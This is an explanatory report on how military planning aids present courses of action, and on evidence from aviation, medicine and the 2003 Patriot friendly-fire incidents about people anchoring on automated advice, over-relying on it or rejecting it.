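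A display that showed only "A 6.7, B 6.6" would put A first without showing the commander that its lead depends on a tiny difference in weights. The ranking is just as sensitive to the individual scores. If an officer gave A 3.5 instead of 4 for avoiding losses, A's total would fall to 6.55 and B would lead.

The total also lets a strength cancel out a weakness. A's speed makes up for its poor score on losses, but a commander may not accept such losses however fast the plan is. The method taught at the captains' school addressed this with screening criteria, which remove any option that fails a minimum standard. If the commander required a score of at least 5 for avoiding losses, A would be removed before anyone added up the scores.

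The total also doesn't show how large a difference each point represents. A's three-point lead over B on speed might represent three hours or 20 minutes. If it is 20 minutes, and the second brigade won't arrive until the afternoon, the lead matters very little.

*Programming Coup D'Oeil* (Gaines, 2010) argues that planners grow attached to the courses of action they have developed and that software does not. This is a fair argument for having a program do the arithmetic. But someone chose the criteria, weights and scale that the program applies every time. If a programmer fixed the weight for speed at 0.5, the commander would be using the programmer's priorities without knowing it.

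A better display would show the separate scores and let the commander change the weights. It could also state that B scores higher than A once the weight on speed falls below about 0.49. She could then spend her time deciding how much speed matters, which she is qualified to judge.

### Maps, plots and storyboards

Side-by-side maps let a commander see at a glance where plans differ, such as when plan A crosses in the north and plan B in the south. They are less useful for plans that use the same ground at different times, and with more than a few maps, she has to remember one while she studies another.

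A trade-off plot puts each plan on a graph, for example with speed on one axis and losses avoided on the other. This makes it easy to spot a plan that is worse than another on both counts. C is more flexible than B, but the graph leaves out flexibility and shows only that C is slower and loses more soldiers, so C looks pointless. Designers can add a third criterion by varying the colour or size of each point, though each addition makes the graph harder to read.

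A branching storyboard shows successive stages of a plan as pictures, with a split wherever the battle could go different ways. It might show B succeeding if the enemy's reserve moves north and stalling if the reserve stays put. This display is the closest to the mental testing that Klein describes. It also helps the commander see what she needs to find out, as in the river example written for Deep Green. But the branches multiply quickly, so the designer has to decide which futures to leave out.

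An early US Army project, described in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Time Stress* (Leddo, O'Connor and colleagues, 1996), tested displays that projected how each COA would turn out. The displays showed officers the strength of both sides, the chance of success and casualties, or the likely movement of the front line. In a small pilot with two versions of a scenario, 10 of the 15 officers who had such displays changed their minds at least once. About 37% of the time, they settled on a COA other than the first they had considered. In a separate ranking of the displays, none of the 17 officers put the standard format first.

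This suggests that seeing projected outcomes can make a commander more willing to give up her first idea. It does not show that the later idea was better, and the chess findings are a reason for caution. One officer stopped as soon as he saw that his first COA had a 50% chance of success, without looking at another.

Leddo and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 56 officers, who worked alone or in pairs. Half had a tool for organising intelligence and a program that projected the outcome of any COA they entered. Officers with the tools did not take significantly longer to recommend a COA. Officers working alone assessed the situation more accurately with the tools. But pairs with the tools tended to recommend risky COAs that were unlikely to succeed in the actual situation.

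Each combination had only nine individuals or pairs, and four of the nine individuals who had the tools did not use them, so the results are weak evidence about displays in general. They do show that projecting each option's outcome does not reliably keep people from choosing a bad option.

### How many options, and how different?

Near-identical plans give the commander more to read without adding ideas, and they can mislead her. If eight out of ten plans are versions of the southern crossing, that crossing may look better supported than it is, since all eight could rest on the same mistaken assumption about the banks. Grouping similar plans, as Schubert and colleagues do, reduces both problems.

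Human staffs sometimes pad the list of options. In ShadowBox Training's *RPD*, Schmitt recalls that as a young Marine officer he followed an unwritten rule to present the preferred COA as the middle option. Once, the battalion commander instead picked the "crazy, off-the-wall option" because he thought it would surprise the enemy, and the unit did poorly in that day's exercise. This is one anecdote from a critic of the doctrinal method, but it shows that a staff required to present a fixed number of options may add COAs it would never want to carry out.

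A poor option can also affect the choice between two good ones. Suppose the list includes a plan D that scores 6 for speed, 7 for avoiding losses and 5 for flexibility. D is as fast as B and worse in both other respects, so nobody should choose it. Adding D doesn't change A or B, but it gives B a plan that it clearly beats. A doesn't clearly beat D, because it is faster but worse at avoiding losses. Consumer researchers call an option like D a decoy, and have found that adding one can draw people towards the option it resembles. Their studies mostly involve ordinary purchases, so they can't show how strongly a decoy would affect an officer choosing a battle plan.

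B equals or beats D on every score, but D may have an advantage that the scores leave out, such as a firm road. It would therefore be safer for the software to move D to a secondary list and state why than to remove it automatically.

Long lists also change how people choose. In laboratory studies, people under time pressure often stop weighing every feature of every option and use a shortcut, such as picking the option that is best on the most important criterion. A commander who cared most about speed and used this shortcut would choose A, however many soldiers were lost. Shortcuts are not always a mistake, because when time is running out, a little information about several good options can be more useful than detailed knowledge of one or two. This is the best laboratory argument for showing a commander more than one plan, and it favours brief summaries over full plans.

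Some consumer and laboratory studies have found that people with more options or information choose less well or put off choosing. Others have found no such effect, particularly when people had as much time as they wanted. These studies don't establish the right number of options for a brigade commander, who has little time and has to live with the result. A sensible display would show her a few plans built on different main ideas and hide their variants until she asked for them.

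## Does a machine's suggestion change which plans people consider?

People who see a computer's plan before working out their own often keep it or stay close to it. They sometimes still look at alternatives, but seeing the computer's plan first can change how they judge those alternatives. The most direct comparison with drawing a plan comes from civil aviation. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots replan flights around storms, some by drawing routes and others with routes from a computer.

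### Three designs for the same task

Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three designs. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each session lasted three hours, about half of it training. Each pilot then worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

All three designs showed a map with the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead. Pilots could keep up to four routes on the screen and compare their fuel, distance and arrival time. The sketching-only design used a simple form of sketching, in which a pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another and the computer worked out altitudes, fuel and timing.

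Pilots with the second design could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. With the third design, the computer displayed a route as soon as the case opened, with the limits set to no turbulence and no rain. These pilots could accept it, ask for another or draw their own.

In Case 1, thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots chose routes north of the storms. In each of the two groups given computer-generated routes, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, which ran fairly close to the storm. Two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six others stayed farther north. Four sketchers worked out detailed routes both north and south of the storm, while none of the other 20 pilots did. Both differences were statistically significant.

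Pilots who had to ask for a route accepted it as readily as those who received one automatically, so in this case the computer's ability to supply a route mattered more than whether it did so unasked. Layton and colleagues considered all the northern routes reasonable, so Case 1 shows that the computer's routes changed pilots' choices, but not that those choices became worse.

### Why drawing made pilots notice the storm

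Layton and colleagues call it shallow to say that the pilots with computer routes relied on them too much, because that doesn't explain what the sketchers did differently.

Partway round the storm, one sketcher had to choose between turning towards the destination, which meant passing close to the forecast storm, and continuing east first. To decide, he zoomed in on that part of the map and saw how little room the shorter leg left. That led him to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Several sketchers talked about the storm moving farther north than predicted.

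Of the 20 pilots with computer routes, 18 looked at the finished route on the national map and decided it seemed fine. They had the same weather data as the pilots who sketched their own routes, but their task didn't require them to examine that turn. All ten pilots who sketched routes displayed the network of air routes, compared with five of the ten who received a suggestion automatically.

This explanation fits what the pilots said aloud, but Layton and colleagues worked it out afterwards. They had predicted that automatic suggestions might make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they had not expected this in Case 1, and they admit they overlooked the uncertainty there themselves. A firmer test would be to show some pilots the computer's route already zoomed in on the turn. If these pilots also moved farther north, the close-up would explain the difference, and drawing would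 be only one way of getting people to look at it.

The same thing could happen at the river. An officer who draws the march to the southern crossing leg by leg has to decide where the tanks leave the road, so she is likely to look at the soft bank. If she instead sees a finished route on a map of the whole area, she may check only its length and timing.

### What drawing missed

In Case 2, pilots flying from Oakland to Joliet could pass north or south of a storm. The southern part of the storm looked smaller, but that side had headwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three sketchers had not looked at the wind display. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with computer routes went north.

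Those 19 did not necessarily understand the winds any better. Only three of the ten pilots who could request a route looked at the wind display. The computer included wind in its calculations, so pilots could get an efficient route without knowing why it was efficient.

Drawing seems to help people notice problems that they have to look at to draw. A sketcher could see a storm beside the leg he was choosing, but the wind was on a separate display. Likewise, an officer drawing a supply route might notice a swamp but miss a fuel shortage.

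### When the computer's route was poor

Layton and colleagues designed Case 3 so that the computer would make a bad suggestion. Thunderstorms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio, and some were too tall to fly over. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms, even though the storms could grow and close the gap. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and rain, the program suggested a better route to the west.

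One pilot in the sketching group chose the poor eastern route, as did three who could request suggestions and four who received one automatically. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe the difference between four pilots and one as four times as many accepting a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but with ten pilots in each of those two groups, a gap at least that large would occur about 30% of the time even if the designs made no difference.

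The pilots' exploration does not fit a simple story in which suggestions narrow the search.

| Pilots out of ten | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: worked out routes in more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: same | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: same | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: same | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

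In Case 3, pilots with the automatic suggestion explored more than anyone else, and the difference was statistically significant, so they clearly did not accept the suggestion blindly. They may have had a head start, since a pilot with an eastern route already on the screen needed to create only a western one to have both.

Several pilots worked out the western route, saw that it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They had no other alternative in mind, so they went back to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. They treated the computer's suggestion as the default and would replace it only with a route that had no faults. One pilot who did this said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

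Drawing leg by leg also caused mistakes. The sketcher who chose the eastern route picked each leg by its distance from the nearest storm and never compared the whole eastern route with a western one. Another sketcher drew a route all the way round the eastern side of the storms, which used 24% more fuel than the better western route. Two others each made six attempts before settling on a route. The close attention that helped in Case 1 can make it harder to compare whole plans.

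The fixed order of the cases may also have affected the results. The computer had given sound advice twice before Case 3, so pilots had some reason to trust it. A commander using a planning aid that was usually right would have similar reason to trust it.

The designs made no clear difference in Case 4, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. Seven pilots with the automatic suggestion took the northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups. The southern route used about 2% more fuel but gave more protection if the storm kept moving north-east. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer had less influence because there were few plausible routes. Pilots also disagreed about whether the extra safety was worth the fuel.

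### Dispatchers and later pilots

Airline dispatchers plan flights from the ground, which makes their work more like that of staff officers. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) draws on both groups and concludes that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation can affect how they assess the situation and judge alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly influence someone to make a poor decision.

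The dispatchers' results make it less likely that the effect is limited to pilots. But they used the same software in the same experiment as the pilots, so their results can't show how far the effect extends to other kinds of planning.

A later experiment with different software found a similar effect. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) had 32 professional pilots choose airports for diverted flights in a simulator. Eight had a plain table of airports, and eight had software that recommended up to three. In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg and the software recommended Hanover. The software did not account for the many other flights that would also divert there and fill the airport.

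Six of the eight pilots who saw recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who saw the plain table. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that its true size is very uncertain. The researchers had told the pilots that the software used only the information in the table, which did not include traffic.

All eight pilots who received recommendations also came up with their own options, for example by looking for familiar airports or asking what the airline preferred. As in Case 3, people considered options besides the computer's suggestion, and many still chose the suggestion.

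Another eight pilots received no recommendations but saw coloured warnings about each airport. Four of them chose Hanover without considering the traffic. The software had marked Berlin's slightly wet runways in red, and some pilots found this hard to ignore even though they thought the runways were safe. This group did not differ significantly from the group with the plain table, so the result is only weak evidence that a display can influence people's choices without recommending anything.

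In another scenario, in which a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, recommendations had no visible effect on the choice of airport. Nearly every pilot chose Casablanca, the nearest suitable one, with or without the software.

### Anchoring on a suggestion and improving it

Anchoring is the tendency of a first figure or proposal to shift people's later judgements towards it. This is useful when the advice is good, but poor advice may influence people just as strongly.

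A larger medical experiment found both a pull toward the machine's suggestions and a way people can benefit from it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, the physicians could choose from 14 to 16 treatments, all of which five specialists had already rated.

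When an AI recommended a single treatment, the share of physicians choosing exactly that treatment rose from 8.0% to 26.8%. The rise did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Physicians who received a recommendation still chose a top-rated treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI.

Physicians often improved poor advice by changing part of it. For example, they might accept the recommended amount of fluid but change the drugs used to raise blood pressure, much as a commander might keep a generated plan's crossing site but move its artillery. However, physicians without AI chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time, which was not significantly different statistically from 56.3%. The experiment shows that people can recover from poor advice, but it does not show that they make better decisions with it.

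Layton and colleagues had proposed that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to compare them. Sivaraman and colleagues tested a related idea by showing other physicians two or three treatments. Compared with physicians without AI, these physicians chose a top-rated treatment about as often (47.9% of the time), but they chose listed treatments more often, whether the list was good or poor. Some disliked getting conflicting suggestions.

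This is a reason not to assume that a longer list will fix the problem. It tests the proposal only indirectly, because the AI listed the treatments with the lowest predicted risk of death, whereas the proposed display would show the best example of each main approach, such as one northern and one southern crossing.

A suggestion can't narrow a search much if people were going to consider only one plan anyway. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), another study of sepsis treatment, found that clinicians rarely weighed several treatment plans, much as Klein's account of experts would predict, and that some adapted the AI's plan to their own style. For people who consider only one plan, a machine's suggestion could add a second rather than replace many others.

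The evidence that machine suggestions narrow people's ideas is clearer in creative work, although creative work is less like military planning. *Inkspire* (2025) describes an experiment in which people designed a character for a chatbot. Those who used an image generator had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than those who worked unaided.

Suggestions can also make different people's ideas more alike. *FocusGen* (2026) cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which access to a language model improved individuals' creative work but reduced the variety across the group. If planning software had the same effect, each brigade might get a sound plan, but the army might become easier to predict. For example, an enemy might recognize a feint because other brigades had already used it.

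### From storms to an enemy

A pilot who flies farther north to avoid a storm gains a safety margin because the storm does not react to the aircraft's route. But if a brigade moves its crossing farther south, the enemy may move too. Drawing a plan might help an officer notice that it depends on where the enemy's reserve is, but she would still have to work out how the enemy would respond.

The defensive planning program by Schubert and colleagues has a fault similar to the one in Case 3. The flight software treated the forecast as certain, and the planning program keeps the enemy on fixed routes. In both cases, the suggestion looks safest when the prediction is exactly right. An enemy can also try to make the prediction wrong, so accepting such a plan without question could do more harm to a commander than to a pilot.

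A brigade staff has more people to catch the error than a pilot planning alone. Wargaming a software-produced plan could direct the staff's attention to its weak points, much as drawing each leg did for the pilots, but only if the staff had time to do it properly.

People working together may also all start from the same suggestion. One of the pilots in the diversion experiment compared a recommendation to a captain who names his favourite airport before asking the first officer, who then agrees. A staff might likewise agree if the commander began the meeting by showing the software's plan. In the experiment by Leddo and colleagues, pairs of officers whose software projected outcomes tended to recommend risky plans, so adding a second person does not guarantee a better check.

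Time pressure could make anchoring stronger. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts who made an estimate, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final answer. They gave the two estimates roughly equal weight, and the AI influenced them more under time pressure. This suggests that a suggestion can sway people even after they have formed their own view. But these experts were judging medical images, and choosing a battle plan may work differently.

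A suggestion can mislead people even when they have plenty of time, as it did the pilots diverting from Hamburg. The US Army hopes to use some of these tools when officers would have little time to work out an alternative. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes Army research on software that would generate and evaluate courses of action during live operations.

Sketching a plan might not give commanders the benefit that drawing gave the pilots in Case 1, because the pilots had to choose every leg of the route. With a military planning aid, an officer might draw one broad arrow across the river and let the software choose the roads, the timing and the place where the tanks leave firm ground. She would then have no reason to zoom in on the bank, even though she had drawn the plan herself.

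## When do people in command systems follow wrong advice?

People seem most likely to follow wrong advice when the decision aid has usually been right, when time is short, and when the facts that would expose the error are missing or hard to reach. The evidence comes from laboratory tasks, a large survey and two fatal accidents in the 2003 Iraq war. It applies more to quick decisions, such as whether to fire at an aircraft, than to choosing a battle plan over several hours. People also reject good advice, and in some conditions that is worse than trusting too readily.

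### Two kinds of error

Researchers divide automation bias errors into two kinds. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes an error of omission as failing to act because the automation gave no alert, and an error of commission as following its incorrect directions.

Suppose the brigade's engineers have reported that the southern bank is too soft for tanks. If the planning aid gives no warning and nobody opens the report, the staff make an error of omission. If the aid recommends sending tanks across there and the staff agree despite having read the report, they make an error of commission. If there were no report and no other sign of the soft bank, the plan would still fail, but this would not be automation bias, because the staff would have had nothing to check the aid against.

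In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who had a very reliable but imperfect aid in a simulated flight task monitored the flight less well than people who had no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it did not point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when instruments that were always correct contradicted it.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey give three explanations for why people follow a decision aid's wrong advice. People save effort by using the aid's answer instead of doing their own search. They treat the aid as an authority that analyses data better than they can. They also share responsibility with it and work less hard, much as people in a group do when others are doing the same job.

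These explanations lead to different predictions. If people are saving effort, they should make more errors when checking takes longer. If they are deferring to authority, they may go wrong even when checking is easy, especially if the aid has a good reputation. Shared responsibility should matter less for a commander, who answers for the result, than for a staff officer who expects someone else to read the plan. All three could operate at once, and it is rarely possible to tell from an accident report which ones did.

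### How to tell bias from bad luck

Someone who follows wrong advice once may have acted sensibly. If an aid is right 98 times out of 100 and a full check takes an hour, a commander with two hours left has good reason to skip some checks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) therefore defines automation bias as relying on an aid more than its reliability justifies.

An experiment needs a comparison group to show that wrong advice changed people's choices. Suppose 100 officers see a poor plan recommended and 40 choose it. If 25 out of another 100 officers choose the same plan with no recommendation, the advice accounts for about 15 of the 40, and the other 25 would probably have chosen it anyway. The comparison between airline pilots who drew routes and those who received them worked this way.

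The experiment also needs cases in which the aid is right, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would score perfectly if all of them were wrong. A full measurement includes the share of wrong advice that people catch, the share of right advice that they reject, and the quality of the decisions they make when they reject advice.

### Imperfect aids in a simulated command task

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people decide which friendly units should engage which enemy targets in a "sensor to shooter" simulation. They worked sometimes by hand and sometimes with one of four aids. One aid only organised the relevant information, while the other three also recommended what to do, in different forms. The researchers set the aids to be right either 80% or 60% of the time.

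People decided significantly faster with correct automation than by hand. When the 80% reliable aids were wrong, all three kinds of recommendation reduced the accuracy of people's decisions more than the information aid did. When the 60% reliable aids were wrong, every kind of aid reduced accuracy.

A likely reason for the first result is that people given organised information still had to compare the units themselves and could notice that something was wrong. People given a recommendation could skip the comparison, and they had reason to, because the aid was right four times out of five. The result matters for option presentation, in which the software does the comparison. But it comes from 18 people making rapid targeting decisions, so it is weak evidence about a staff that spends hours on one plan.

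Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated systems, reviews research on this problem in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argues that people tend not to look for contrary information once they accept a computer's solution as correct, and that time pressure can make this worse. She advises against high levels of automation in military command, where conditions change quickly and no aid is perfectly reliable. Much of her evidence comes from aviation.

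Cummings's work on strike planning, which includes matching missiles to targets, led to the more specific hypothesis that planners under time pressure will use automated tools more to cope with the workload. The pathology experts described earlier similarly gave an AI's estimate more influence when they had less time. But people in a hurry also tend to stick to one way of solving a problem, even a poor one. A planner who starts by hand may therefore keep working by hand and ignore a tool that would have helped.

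### A survey in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment to find out how experience with AI affects reliance on it. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and some or all of the aircraft's markings were hidden.

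In most rounds, the participant gave an answer, an aid recommended one, and the participant could then switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the aid was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

People least familiar with AI had a 19% chance of switching after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 29% among the moderately familiar and fell to 22% among the most familiar. The pattern was the same on an index that also covered knowledge and experience, with the chance of switching rising from 20% to 25% and then falling to 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, over-reliance among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know most.

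The data show clearly that willingness to switch rises and then falls. The evidence that errors follow the same pattern is weaker, because the main measure counts every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one. A person who switches often may be gullible or may be good at recognising sound advice.

The switching rates are also hard to judge because the advice was no better than chance, with two possible answers and an aid that was right about half the time. The aid would have disagreed with about half of all first answers, however good those answers were. Across human and AI aids, people switched in 23% of rounds, so if they switched only after a disagreement, they did so in about 46% of disagreements. That was too often for advice no better than chance, but they had no way of knowing how poor it was, and in half the cases they had read that the aid was thoroughly tested.

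One further result does support the idea that knowledge improves judgement. Among people who had done worst in practice, and whose first answer was wrong when the AI suggested the right one, final accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But this covers only good advice, and without the matching figure for bad advice we can't tell whether people with more AI background were better at judging the advice or just more willing to follow it.

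The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little because junior personnel do such identification tasks and have no special heuristics for AI. Their argument is reasonable for the task they chose, but less so for a colonel choosing a crossing site. The fall at the top of the curve is based on fairly few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1.

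Writing about nuclear stability, Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. This depends largely on the kind of experience. In the survey, familiarity meant having heard about AI from friends or the news. Long use of one reliable system can make the bias more likely, as it did with CADET's users, who stopped inspecting its plans step by step once they were confident in it.

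### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US units. Nine were against ballistic missiles and the other two (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Hawley works for the US Army Research Laboratory, which examined the accidents after the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked it to.

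The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry's findings. As the Tornado began its descent, the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed the symbol for one heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent a signal that a friendly aircraft's identification equipment should answer automatically, but they received no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and chose to do so.

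The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which the system misclassified as a ballistic missile.

The RAF inquiry into the Tornado case listed eight contributory factors, and the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, although the case looks like an error of commission. The table groups the main factors and compares them with what the crew could have done in that minute.

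| Type of cause | What went wrong | Could the crew have put it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world instead of the Iraqi threat, and the descending Tornado met them | Only by doubting the classification |
| Doctrine | Crews were supposed to engage early, and the self-defence rules let them fire | Only by waiting longer than doctrine encouraged |
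| Training | Crews practised on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms | No |
| Communications | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace | Partly, through a radio relay with a nearby battery |
| Identification | The Tornado's equipment had a fault its crew did not know about, and the battery lacked the codes for a second identification mode | No |

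The inquiry found that if the crew had held their fire, the Tornado would probably have been reclassified as its flight path changed, so more scepticism might have saved it. But the crew did make the check available to them, and the lack of a reply was consistent with the software's classification. An unbiased crew following the same rules with the same information might also have fired.

The effect of display design is harder to separate from that of other factors. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures were poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. Its full report is classified, and the public summary does not describe the displays' faults. The only display feature the Tornado inquiry mentions is the symbol. A symbol for a definite missile does not show the crew that the classification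 is a guess based on speed, direction and a missing reply. However, no inquiry has shown that a different symbol would have changed the decision.

### A system built for a different war

Hawley traces the accidents to decisions that developers and commanders made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not account for it. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its units adopted a culture that the Army's investigators described as "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

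Hawley diagnoses automation bias but warns against placing too much blame on the operators, who did what the Army had trained them to do. The Army had often assigned inexperienced people to the key positions, and its investigators criticised training that consisted of rote drills. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on a briefing in which the Army acknowledged that it had trained Patriot's control officers mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had deteriorated.

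That training made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which hesitation could be fatal, but in Iraq in 2003 there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile engagements during a month in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or over 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

How often a missile symbol is wrong depends on the ratio of missiles to friendly aircraft. Two of the 11 engagements were mistaken, an error rate of 18%. If crews had faced 900 missiles instead of nine and still shot down two friendly aircraft, the rate would have been 0.2%. The software would have been equally likely to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile in either case, but a crew that fired at every missile symbol would have been wrong far more often with nine missiles than with 900.

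A planning aid could go wrong in the same way. If its developers tested it only on attacks across open ground, a staff might come to trust it after dozens of good plans and then rely on it to plan a river crossing.

### Patriot and AEGIS

The US Navy's AEGIS does for ships much of what the Army's Patriot does on land, and the two have similar manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes. Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare how the two services use them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy favours human decisions and has several qualified sailors help identify a radar track. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that identification equipment may be faulty.

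In at least one of the 2003 accidents involving the Patriot missile system, according to Kahn and colleagues, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. A confirmation step protects against software errors only if the person has the time, information and training to disagree.

The Navy's approach did not prevent the 1988 Vincennes shootdown either, which killed nearly 300 people and led to the TADMUS research. Kahn and colleagues write that AEGIS correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

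The comparison shows that an organisation can use similar technology in very different ways and still have a disaster. It can't show which policy is safer, because the accidents happened 15 years apart, in different wars and against different threats, and nobody can count how many sound decisions each policy produced.

### Rejecting good advice

The Vincennes is the best-known military case in which people acted against correct information from an automated system. The crew seem to have misread or overlooked the information rather than considered and rejected it, so the case is not a clear example of distrust.

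Accident records will make over-reliance look like a larger problem than under-reliance, whether or not it is, because under-reliance leaves fewer traces. A board of inquiry investigates when software misleads a crew into shooting down an aircraft, but nobody investigates when a staff rejects a good generated plan and takes the hill six hours later with its own, because nobody knows what the rejected plan would have achieved.

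Experiments suggest what makes people stop using automated aids. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that civil air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand. With imperfect automation, their performance fell significantly and they felt more confident about working without it. That confidence could be a healthy response to a poor aid. It becomes harmful if it persists after the fault is fixed, for example when a staff that saw the first version of a planning aid fail won't use the third.

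People's responses also depend on the kind of mistake the aid makes. Dixon and Wickens found in 2006 that false alarms mainly make people slower to act on a warning, while missed events mainly make them less willing to relax when the aid gives no warning. If a planning aid highlights 20 conflicts over the bridge and 18 are harmless, an officer may stop reading them and miss the two that matter. If it misses conflicts, she has to check the whole matrix herself, which takes the time the aid was meant to save.

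Researchers disagree about whether false alarms or misses are worse. Dixon and colleagues found in 2007 that an aid prone to false alarms hurt performance on the task it supported more than one prone to misses. The air traffic controllers, however, showed a marginal trend toward worse performance when the automation missed conflicts. The answer probably depends on how easily people can verify a warning and how much else they have to do.

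People may also discount advice because of its source. In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, a human analyst described as well tested persuaded more people to switch than an AI described the same way. When the description said that training was unfinished, the AI persuaded more people. The advice was equally good in all these conditions, so people were responding to how the adviser was described.

Confidence in one's own ability also had an effect. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after advice from an AI, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Switching less often is sensible if practice scores reflect skill. An experienced commander has similar reason to trust her own judgement if her experience fits the situation.

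### When the same habits help and hurt

A simple model shows how over-reliance and under-reliance trade off. A planning aid recommends a plan, and an officer accepts it or replaces it with her own. The chance that the final plan works is

p(1 − r) + p·r·g + (1 − p)·d·g

where p is the chance that the advice is right, r is the chance that she rejects right advice, d is the chance that she catches wrong advice, and g is the chance that her replacement works. The first term covers good advice that she accepts. The second covers good advice that she needlessly replaces with a plan that also works, and the third covers bad advice that she catches and replaces successfully.

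Suppose she rejects 5% of right advice, catches 30% of wrong advice, and produces a working plan 70% of the time. If the aid is right 90% of the time, the chance of success is

0.855 + 0.0315 + 0.021 = 0.91

which is much better than the 0.70 she would achieve alone. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, the chance is

0.57 + 0.021 + 0.084 = 0.68

and she would do slightly better without it. With these habits, the aid helps her only if it is right more than about 63% of the time.

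The next table adds other habits. The numbers are invented and keep g at 0.70.

| Officer's habits | Right advice rejected (r) | Wrong advice caught (d) | Success when aid is 90% right | Success when aid is 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Trusting | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Suspicious | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Discerning | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
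| Ignores the aid | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The suspicious officer rejects far more of the aid's wrong advice than the trusting officer does, but she also rejects half of its good advice. In familiar conditions, where the aid is right 90% of the time, she produces about nine fewer successful plans per hundred than the trusting officer, but in new conditions, where it is right 60% of the time, she produces about six more. An inquiry into a failure in the new conditions would blame the trusting officer, even though her habits had led to more successful plans until then.

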